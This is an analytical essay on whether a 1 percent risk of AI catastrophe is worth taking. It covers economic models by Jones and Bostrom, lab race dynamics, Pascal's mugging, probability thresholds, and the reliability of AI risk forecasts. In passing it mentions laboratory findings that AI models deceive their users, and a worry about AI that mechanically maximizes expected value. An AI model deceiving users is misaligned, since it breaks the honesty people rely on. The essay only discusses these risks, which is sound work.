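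As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption, so at some point they should stop accepting even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

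| γ | Extinction risk per year of AI | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | none | 0% |

A society with γ = 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of ending human existence to become 55 times as rich. Jones calls this result surprising in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*. If the yearly risk doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the total risk the society should accept falls from one in three to zero, but nobody knows the yearly risk to within a factor of two. Jones says he made up both values to illustrate the trade-off.

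The ceiling on well-being limits how much risk is worth taking, however rich AI makes people. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, well-being today is six sevenths of its maximum. Infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, so nobody should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it. With γ = 3, the limit falls to 1 in 13.

A single 1 percent risk is well below both limits. To make up for it, AI would have to raise everyone's consumption permanently by a little over 6 percent, which is about three years of ordinary American growth. This holds whether γ is 1, 2 or 3, so the shape of the curve hardly affects a small risk, though it matters a lot for large ones. If the only alternative to a one-time 1 percent risk is giving up AI forever, Jones's assumptions favor taking the risk for fairly modest gains.

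Longer lives can justify much larger risks. Jones points out that a fall in ordinary death rates is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so it doesn't lose its value the way extra money does. Someone with 40 years left who cares only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death if surviving meant living 80 more years. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI would extend lives that much.

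### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also keep the technology and spend money to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

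Jones then builds a model with a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years. Spending cannot remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

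The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending at that rate for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the cost of only one year of spending but the safety that ten years of spending would buy. If so, the simulation results are too high as well.

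Jones's starting point still gives a usable test. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of a 1 percent risk. That seems achievable if useful safety work remains unfunded, but Jones assumes rather than measures how effective the spending would be.

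### The deaths that waiting would cause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for accepting a high risk. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a heart patient who will die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure most of what kills them.

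Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. Success would therefore add 1,360 years and catastrophe would take away 40, so the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 percent.

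The 97 percent break-even probability depends heavily on the length of those future lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent. It also falls if people care less about years far in the future. With the 3 percent yearly discount rate that Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, it drops to about 44 percent.

None of these changes comes close to making a 1 percent risk not worth taking. To break even at 1 percent, each living person would have to stand to lose 99 times 1,360 years, or about 135,000 years. Even without any cure for aging, 1 percent of humanity, about 81 million people, dies every 16 months at a rate of 170,000 deaths a day.

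The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain from a quick success, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about poverty, since extra consumption matters more to people who have little. But a poor country also bears the full risk of extinction, and neither model guarantees it a share of the benefits.

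### Critics of Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that counting only existing people leaves out most of what he and many others care about. He also doubts that ordinary people want what the model gives them. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That may be true, but the same people accept small risks of death for much less, such as when they drive to work. Their reaction could come as much from disbelief in the 1,000 years as from refusal to take the risk.

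Readers made further objections in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit complained that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's wishes. Existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, including a world that continues after them. Another reader argued that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

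The formula can include that outcome by making L larger. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as an ordinary life is good, the loss would be 1,440 years instead of 40, and the break-even probability would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent. This would reverse the conclusion for anyone who puts the risk at 60 percent, but it makes little difference at 1 percent.

Ordinary medical research might also extend lives without superintelligence. A reader objected that Bostrom examines this possibility only as a variation and gives it no probability. If it happened soon, fewer people would die during the wait for superintelligence, which would then have less benefit to add. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer.

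He also told his critics that he considers this standpoint only one part of a more complicated view about what to do, and he notes that governments usually care far more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. A reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. Anyone using the 97 percent figure to defend a real project would have to defend that indifference too.

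### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. Häggström quotes a claim from Bostrom's earlier work that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That reduction is one chance in 100 million of saving humanity, so the claim requires a future of at least 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times the number now alive.

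Whether adding those people makes a 1 percent risk unacceptable depends on the alternative. If the alternative is never to build superintelligence, future people would lose everything in a catastrophe but would also gain from a success that they would otherwise never have. In Jones's growth model, population size and the discount rate cancel out for this reason, so the answer is the same with or without later generations.

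If the alternative is to build the technology later and more safely, future people still get nearly all of its benefits and are more likely to exist. Counting them therefore strengthens the case for waiting much more than the case for giving up the technology.

People disagree about whether preventing a life from starting is a loss and, if so, how much weight to give it. Someone can care about later generations without counting each future person as equal to a living one. In his spending model, Jones adds a single future generation the size of the present one. He values each newborn, with a whole life ahead, at twice a middle-aged adult, so adding this generation triples the value of what extinction would destroy.

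Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving full weight to every possible future person would require people today to reduce extinction risk even if it meant extreme sacrifices. They don't think a democratic government can base its policy on that. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which looks mainly at the lives of existing citizens, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

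A reader quoted in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* makes the related objection that Jones's model overvalues options that risk extinction. Jones measures the loss from extinction by adding up the lives it would cut short. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be worse than that, for instance because it would end every language, family and unfinished project, should set L higher and accept less risk.

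### Now, later or never

Most decisions about launching a system include the option to delay, not just to launch today or give it up forever. A delay can make the system safer, and it keeps the choice open, because people can still launch later but can't reverse an extinction. Its main drawback for existing people is that some of them die while waiting.

Bostrom uses a timing model to compare the risk of catastrophe with the benefits. He assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year before a launch, and that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion every year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years.

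*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that, in this basic model, a starting risk of 1 percent favors launching immediately unless safety research removes 99 percent of the risk per year. Even then, the best delay is less than two months. This is because waiting a year exposes each person to a 2.5 percent chance of dying, which is more than the whole risk from the launch.

Suppose that a delay would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Launching today gives each person an expected 0.99 × 1,400, or 1,386 years. Launching later gives each person still alive an expected 0.995 × 1,400, or 1,393 years, so the delay adds at most seven years of life per person. Since each year of waiting takes away an average of about 34 years of life per person, people should wait no longer than two and a half months.

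This limit is too short because it is based on a death rate higher than the real one. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. People do have about 40 years left on average, but most deaths occur among the old, so fewer people die in the next few years than a constant rate implies. With the real number of deaths, a delay of up to eight or nine months is justified if it halves the risk.

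Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait longer. If every life counted equally and the future held 10¹⁶ people, lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would save an average of 50 trillion lives, as many as are lost in about 800,000 years at the present death rate. But humanity might not last that long without superintelligence, because nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers would remain.

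Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk of extinction from other causes during a delay. If the only goal is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, waiting makes sense as long as each extra year lowers the launch risk by more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. If other causes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, halving a 1 percent launch risk justifies a delay of up to five years. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same reduction justifies up to fifty years.

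| What the decision maker counts | Longest worthwhile delay to halve a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Life-years of existing people, with 2.5% dying each year | 2.5 months |
| Life-years of existing people, with 62 million dying each year | 8 to 9 months |
| Humanity's survival, with a yearly background risk of 1 in 1,000 | 5 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a yearly background risk of 1 in 10,000 | 50 years |

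A larger starting risk justifies a longer wait, even when only existing people count. In Bostrom's model, with the death rate he uses, cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 would justify a delay of almost five years. So people who disagree about how long to wait may disagree about the size of the risk, whose lives count, or how quickly safety research works.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the AI system exists, because engineers can then test it and use it to help with their work. He would therefore move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for months, or at most a few years, just before putting it into wide use. If the pause came ten years too early, researchers might learn little about the system they eventually have to control.

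Testing can help decide when to end such a pause, but it measures small risks poorly. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe. A system with a 1 percent risk would then pass ten tests in a row about 90 percent of the time, and one with a 5 percent risk about 60 percent. Ten passes are only about 1.5 times as likely from the safer system, so they wouldn't show that the risk was as low as 1 percent. A late pause also requires the people in charge to be willing to stop when they have a working system and rivals close behind.

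### "Others will build it anyway"

A laboratory may accept all these calculations and still go ahead, because it thinks stopping would only let a competitor get there first. If that is true, it should hold itself responsible only for the difference its own decision makes to the risk.

Suppose a laboratory's system would carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a rival would be 90 percent likely to build an equally dangerous one if the laboratory stopped. Stopping would leave a risk of 0.9 percent. Going ahead would raise it to 1 percent, and the added 0.1 percentage points amount to an expected loss of about 8 million lives, as many as Gowers hoped mathematicians might save.

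The result depends on the rival. If the rival's system carried a 2 percent risk, stopping would leave a total risk of 1.8 percent, so going ahead would lower it by 0.8 percentage points. But if competition makes both companies careless and raises the risk to 1.5 percent whoever wins, going ahead adds 0.6 percentage points compared with leaving an equally careful rival to work alone. A laboratory that relies on this argument needs evidence that it is safer than its rivals and that its presence doesn't hurry them. Its rivals can make the same claim, but they can't all be safer than one another.

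The argument also reduces the benefits the laboratory can claim. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would build the system, the world is just as likely to get its cures and economic growth without this laboratory. If the rival is equally careful, the laboratory adds a tenth of both the risk and the benefit, so the break-even probability stays the same and a gamble that was bad for the world is still bad.

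The laboratory doesn't share the profit and prestige of winning with its rivals. Jones notes that AI laboratories cause huge harms and benefits to other people, and he thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. A founder who expects success to double the value of their own life would break even at a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, even if a 1 percent chance is too high for everyone else. Binder found that selfish actors who want to survive should still accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. He worries that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the total risk, presumably because more people would launch a system if it were safer.

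The argument that others will build it anyway also depends on one company's system replacing another's. If several companies each launch a system that could cause a catastrophe, each launch adds to the total risk. Five independent launches at 1 percent each give a total risk of about 4.9 percent, and if one company stays out, the total falls by nearly a percentage point.

The argument can be sound for one company and still fail for all of them together. If the first of five equally careful laboratories to finish creates a 1 percent risk and the others then stop, each can truthfully say that dropping out alone would change very little. But if all five agreed to stop, the risk would disappear for as long as they kept to the agreement. A government that can stop every laboratory in its country therefore makes a much bigger difference than any single company, and two rival governments acting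 together make an even bigger one.

Bostrom lists ways an agreed pause could backfire, including work moving to less careful countries, secret programs, military projects exempt from the rules, and a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. He is more favorable to a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months. That might be long enough for the delay that halves a 1 percent risk if only existing people count, but it is much too short for the delays of five or fifty years.

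He suggests that two countries that are almost level both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centers are idle, so that neither has to rely on the other's word.

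## When a chance is small enough to ignore

In a calculation of expected loss, a tiny chance of an enormous harm can count as much as a large chance of a smaller one. A one-in-a-billion chance of 80 quadrillion deaths has the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive. However unlikely a threat is, someone can imagine a harm large enough to make it outweigh every ordinary danger. People who dismiss warnings about AI sometimes suspect that the warnings rely on the size of the harm to make up for a negligible probability.

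### Pascal's mugging

In a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky named the problem after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you give him five dollars. That number is far larger than 3^^^3, which is itself a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high.

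Under the standard formal versions of Occam's razor, the number of threatened victims can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. These versions make a hypothesis less probable only as its description gets longer, and 3^^^^3 takes just a few symbols to describe. Yudkowsky considered also penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but he worried that this would raise the probability that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing.

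Bostrom (2009) retold the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal’s mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal sensibly answers that he finds the bigger promise much harder to believe, because he doubts the man has that much money.

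The mugger then claims he can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic. He asks how likely it is that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the same probability applies to promises of every size. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

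Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might just as easily kill the people because someone paid him. The two possibilities would cancel out, as they do when dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Others replied that people carry out their threats at least slightly more often than they do the opposite, and that a slight difference is enough with so many lives at stake.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory solution. He was worried about an AI that calculates expected values without detecting that something has gone wrong.

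The same arithmetic can justify causing a catastrophe. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines Satan offering to flip a coin for humanity every 50 years. Tails means everyone on Earth suffers terribly until the next flip, and heads means a vast number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in a billion years is one in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than there are atoms in the visible universe. With enough planets on offer, accepting has the higher expected value, although it almost guarantees a billion years of torture. By this reasoning, a company that promised a large enough utopia could defend a project that would almost certainly end in disaster.

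The mugger's argument assumes that every chance above zero counts, that value has no limit, and that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Most replies either put a limit on value or set a threshold below which a probability doesn't count. A few philosophers accept the conclusion.

### Thresholds

Risk managers call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that they borrowed the term from a legal maxim, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". His example is the risk of a fatal car accident, which he ignores in daily life.

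Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed very different thresholds. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet reasoned similarly and arrived at 1 in 144,768. More recently, Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds. Pascal could refuse to pay the mugger under any of the three, but under Monton's he would have to pay if he thought the mugger a little over five times as likely to keep his promise.

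Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of similar gambles, because gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for that to happen with such unlikely gambles. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on choices by countless people. This reply works for chances of one in a million. But if all 8 billion people took a gamble with Pascal's odds, the chance that even one of them would win would be less than one in a million.

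Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any usable rule has to allow a margin of error. He concludes that since people may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that a rule to ignore anything below one in a million would need its own margin of error. People could then ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. Wilkinson also points out that Smith seems to prefer a threshold that depends on the choice. When a choice has a limited number of possible outcomes, the threshold can be set below the probability of the least likely one. That wouldn't help Pascal, because there are only two outcomes in his case, and the threshold would be below the probability that the mugger keeps his promise.

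### How thresholds go wrong

Whether a risk falls below a threshold depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over the next ten years. Ten years contain about 87,700 hours, so the chance of extinction in any one hour is about 1 in 8.8 million. Someone who used Buffon's threshold and considered each hour separately would ignore the risk in every hour, and so the whole 1 percent. Under Monton's threshold, the same would happen with periods of just under 16 microseconds.

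In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives a similar example about a pandemic and says it would be mad to ignore a high total risk for this reason. Grouping equally good or bad outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem, because every extra hour of human life may add a little value, so outcomes that differ by only an hour may not be equally good or bad.

She describes a better rule called tail discounting, which ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes. If nothing is worse than early extinction, someone who used this rule with Buffon's threshold would ignore extinction in roughly the first five weeks but still count the other 99 percent of the risk. However, a clever trader could get people who use the rule to pay for something they could have kept for free.

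Small risks can also add up when many people ignore them separately. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and every town allows a chemical if the chance that it will kill any resident is below 1 in 1,000. In a town of 500 people that chance is about 1 in 2,000, so the town allows the chemical. If 20,000 such towns do the same, the chemical reaches 10 million people and kills about ten. The chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000.

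*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that cases like this leave defenders of thresholds with no good option. If each town applies the threshold separately, together they ignore an almost certain death. A regulator who applies it to everyone has to include people who will be exposed to the chemical in the future, as well as the risks from other chemicals that may come later. Nobody can predict all of that, and a threshold that requires so much calculation saves no work.

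Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold to policies instead of single decisions. A regulator would then ask what happens if every town allows every chemical of this kind. This accounts for the combined risk across towns, but the regulator still has to guess how often similar choices will come up.

Other defenders say that thresholds are useful in practice, even if they fail as a theory. Stefánsson and Lundgren respond to a defense of this kind by Aven and Seif in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The defense has some merit, since nobody has time to calculate every risk of crossing a room. But a rule that saves effort on minor matters gives a government no reason to skip the calculation when the whole population is at stake.

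Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a threshold based on abnormality rather than probability. Roughly, people may ignore outcomes that would be abnormal given their evidence. This rule is hard to apply to a technology that nobody has built yet, because there is no record of how such technologies normally turn out.

### Capping value

Pascal could also refuse if extra happy days eventually stopped adding much value. If no number of happy days is worth more than 10 quadrillion times the one he would give up, then a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of getting them is worth at most that one day. This limit could be very high, since 10 quadrillion days is about 27 trillion years.

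A cap on value is harder to defend when the value lies in many people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that under such a cap, the value of helping someone today depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere. If there had been enough good lives in distant galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson similarly objects that ancient Egypt's history shouldn't affect whom people help now. A cap on harm seems even less plausible, since another year of agony is no less bad because others have already suffered.

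For anyone who counts only people alive now, though, the loss from extinction is already capped at about 8 billion lives. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, the expected loss is less than a millionth of one life, so the threat has almost no weight. Counting future generations removes that cap. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the same odds mean an expected loss of one life, and someone can always imagine a larger future.

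### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson defends what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that even the smallest chance of a benefit is better than any certain benefit if the uncertain benefit is large enough.

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the view for disasters too. In that version, a government should accept the certain loss of a city to remove a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster.

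Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings show that people often wrongly ignore a 1 percent chance, but they are much weaker evidence that it is wrong to ignore a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

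His other main argument is that the alternatives are worse. For example, he thinks multiplying everything at stake by the same number shouldn't change which of two gambles is better. If value is capped, it can, because doubling a benefit that is already near the cap adds almost nothing.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of risky choices has an unpleasant implication. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

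Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that every trade is worth taking, because following it means giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. They call a theory timid if it implies stopping somewhere, because at that point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. The only other option is to hold that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. That means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

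The usual replies to the mugger run into the same trouble. Suppose the dying person puts no limit on the value of extra years and uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. They would accept 9,205 trades and refuse the next one, which takes the chance of success just below the threshold. That refusal is timid, since the prize would have been ten times as large. They have also already swapped a certain year of life for a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night, which seems reckless. A cap on the value of extra years would stop them much earlier, but they would be refusing an enormous increase in life to avoid a tiny risk.

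Beckstead and Thomas spend most of their paper on the problems with being reckless or timid, but they say they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either. An odd consequence is therefore not enough reason to reject a threshold or a cap, because anyone who rejects both has to accept some other odd consequence. Most of these consequences appear only at extremely small probabilities. I would worry more about a theory whose odd consequences appeared at the probabilities people face.

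### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected losses can grow without limit even when nobody is making an absurd threat. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman presented a "dismal theorem", which describes conditions under which the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite even though the worst outcomes are very unlikely.

This can happen when a probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times less likely. A disaster that kills 10,000 people then has a 1 in 1,000 chance, one that kills 100,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and so on. Each size of disaster adds ten expected deaths, so the total has no limit if disasters can be arbitrarily large. If each tenfold increase were a hundred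 times less likely, the total would never reach 12. Because only 8 billion people are alive, even the fat-tailed total stops at about 70 expected deaths.

Weitzman measured harm in lost consumption and assumed that each further loss hurts more than the one before, without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also argued that people have too little data to know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and that this fattens the tail. Under these assumptions, protecting future consumption has infinite expected value unless the modeler limits how bad things can get. Weitzman concluded that the value may depend heavily on where the modeler sets that limit, not that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

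William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem is important for choosing probability distributions but holds only under limited conditions. He objected in particular to assuming that harm grows without limit as consumption falls to zero, since society would then have to spend almost any amount to avoid a tiny chance of that outcome. His objection amounts to capping the harm, and anyone who accepts it still has to decide how bad the worst case is.

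### Where 1 percent falls

Price (2023) proposes his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks well-qualified people forget this when they talk about AI, and he criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Hospitals investigate many harmless chest pains because missing a heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, Price thinks people who want to set aside the risk of extinction need a stronger case than those who want to investigate it.

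Price doesn't specify how quickly the bar should fall. Suppose a society ignores a chance of losing seven people when it is below 1 in 10,000. If the bar fell in exact proportion as the harm grew, the society could ignore a chance of losing 8 billion people only when it was below about 1 in 11 trillion. The bar would keep falling as the imagined harm grew, so the mugger could still get his five dollars by naming a large enough harm. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. Even that rate would be far too high for an activity that could end humanity and took place as often as flights do, because it would allow several such disasters a year.

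He considers the Pascal's mugging objection and agrees that a large enough claimed harm could otherwise justify forbidding almost anything. He answers that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are in any case "very far from tiny". The thresholds and examples above show how far from tiny they are.

| Probability | How many times smaller than 1 percent |
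|---|---|
| Buffon's threshold, 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Condorcet's threshold, 1 in 144,768 | about 1,450 |
| Price's bound from aviation, 1 in 10 million | 100,000 |
| Monton's threshold, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 20 trillion |
| Pascal's credence in the mugger, 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 trillion |

A mugger could also claim that his threat is likely, so Price's answer works only if there is some reason to believe the claimed probabilities. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives some reason to believe them but doesn't prove them. Even the superforecasters' much lower estimate, roughly 0.3 percent, is 30 times Buffon's threshold.

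People use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, which *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* calls a "bastardized version" of the problem. A 1 percent chance is well within the range that people insure against and doctors warn patients about. Someone can still decide that the risk is worth taking, but only after comparing it with the benefits.

The Pascalian objection makes more sense for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe many orders of magnitude lower, but that takes a great deal of confidence. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that AI can't cause a catastrophe, and would put the risk at 5 percent if the argument failed. The skeptic has to be more than 99.8 percent sure that the argument is sound to get below Buffon's threshold. Monton's threshold requires the chance of a mistake to be less than 1 in 100 trillion, and I doubt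 anyone can claim that about an argument about future technology.

People who accept the 1 percent can also raise this objection if they doubt that their own actions will change it. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each would on average have a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Under Buffon's threshold, each of them could ignore that chance and find other work. But together they would save an expected 8 million lives, or 800 each.

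Kosonen considers this the strongest argument for ignoring such risks, but illustrates its flaw with an imagined asteroid heading for Earth. Many defense systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, and together they would probably succeed. But if every operator ignores tiny chances and wants to avoid the small cost of firing, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. Under a sensible rule, the operators would have to consider what they can do together, and a group of researchers could then no longer treat its work as pointless.

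A laboratory director deciding whether to launch a system with a 1 percent risk has much less reason to raise this objection. If no one else would build it, refusing removes the whole risk. Even if an equally careful rival is 90 percent likely to build it anyway, refusing lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times Buffon's threshold.

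## Deciding when the probability is itself a guess

A decision maker who compares a 1 percent risk with a break-even point needs a source for the 1 percent. For a new drug, it can come from trials on thousands of patients, but for AI it comes from somebody's judgment. Critics object that multiplying a guess by 8 billion lives doesn't make the guess more reliable.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, as at a roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where they can't. Deep uncertainty is the current term for situations where the evidence doesn't single out one probability for an outcome.

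### The case against guessed probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the objection most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept that governments may have to act before there is proof of a danger. But they argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and it can't give any if the forecaster has none. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, everyone would ask for the evidence.

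Since there are no past AI catastrophes to count, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as substitutes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds, drawing on Hájek, that a forecaster has to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before giving it a probability. 'New technology going wrong' and 'species-level catastrophe' lead to very different numbers, and the evidence favors neither description.

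A tested theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. Forecasts about AI have no comparable basis. Some start from a guess at how much computation the human brain performs, which has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI. Researchers can show in a laboratory that an AI model deceives its users, but they have no theory for getting from that result to a 15 percent chance of extinction.

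Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we could tell from a forecaster's record on other questions whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine an exact forecaster, who always states the true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The cautious forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster was 95 percent likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

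Those totals assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. A tournament could also look for the bias directly by asking only about rare events, since someone who gives each of 300 such events a 1 percent chance should see about three happen. So the bias is easier to detect than the essay suggests. But a good record on volcanic eruptions and stock market crashes wouldn't show that a forecaster understands superintelligence.

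Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their essay leaves out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the omission by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof.

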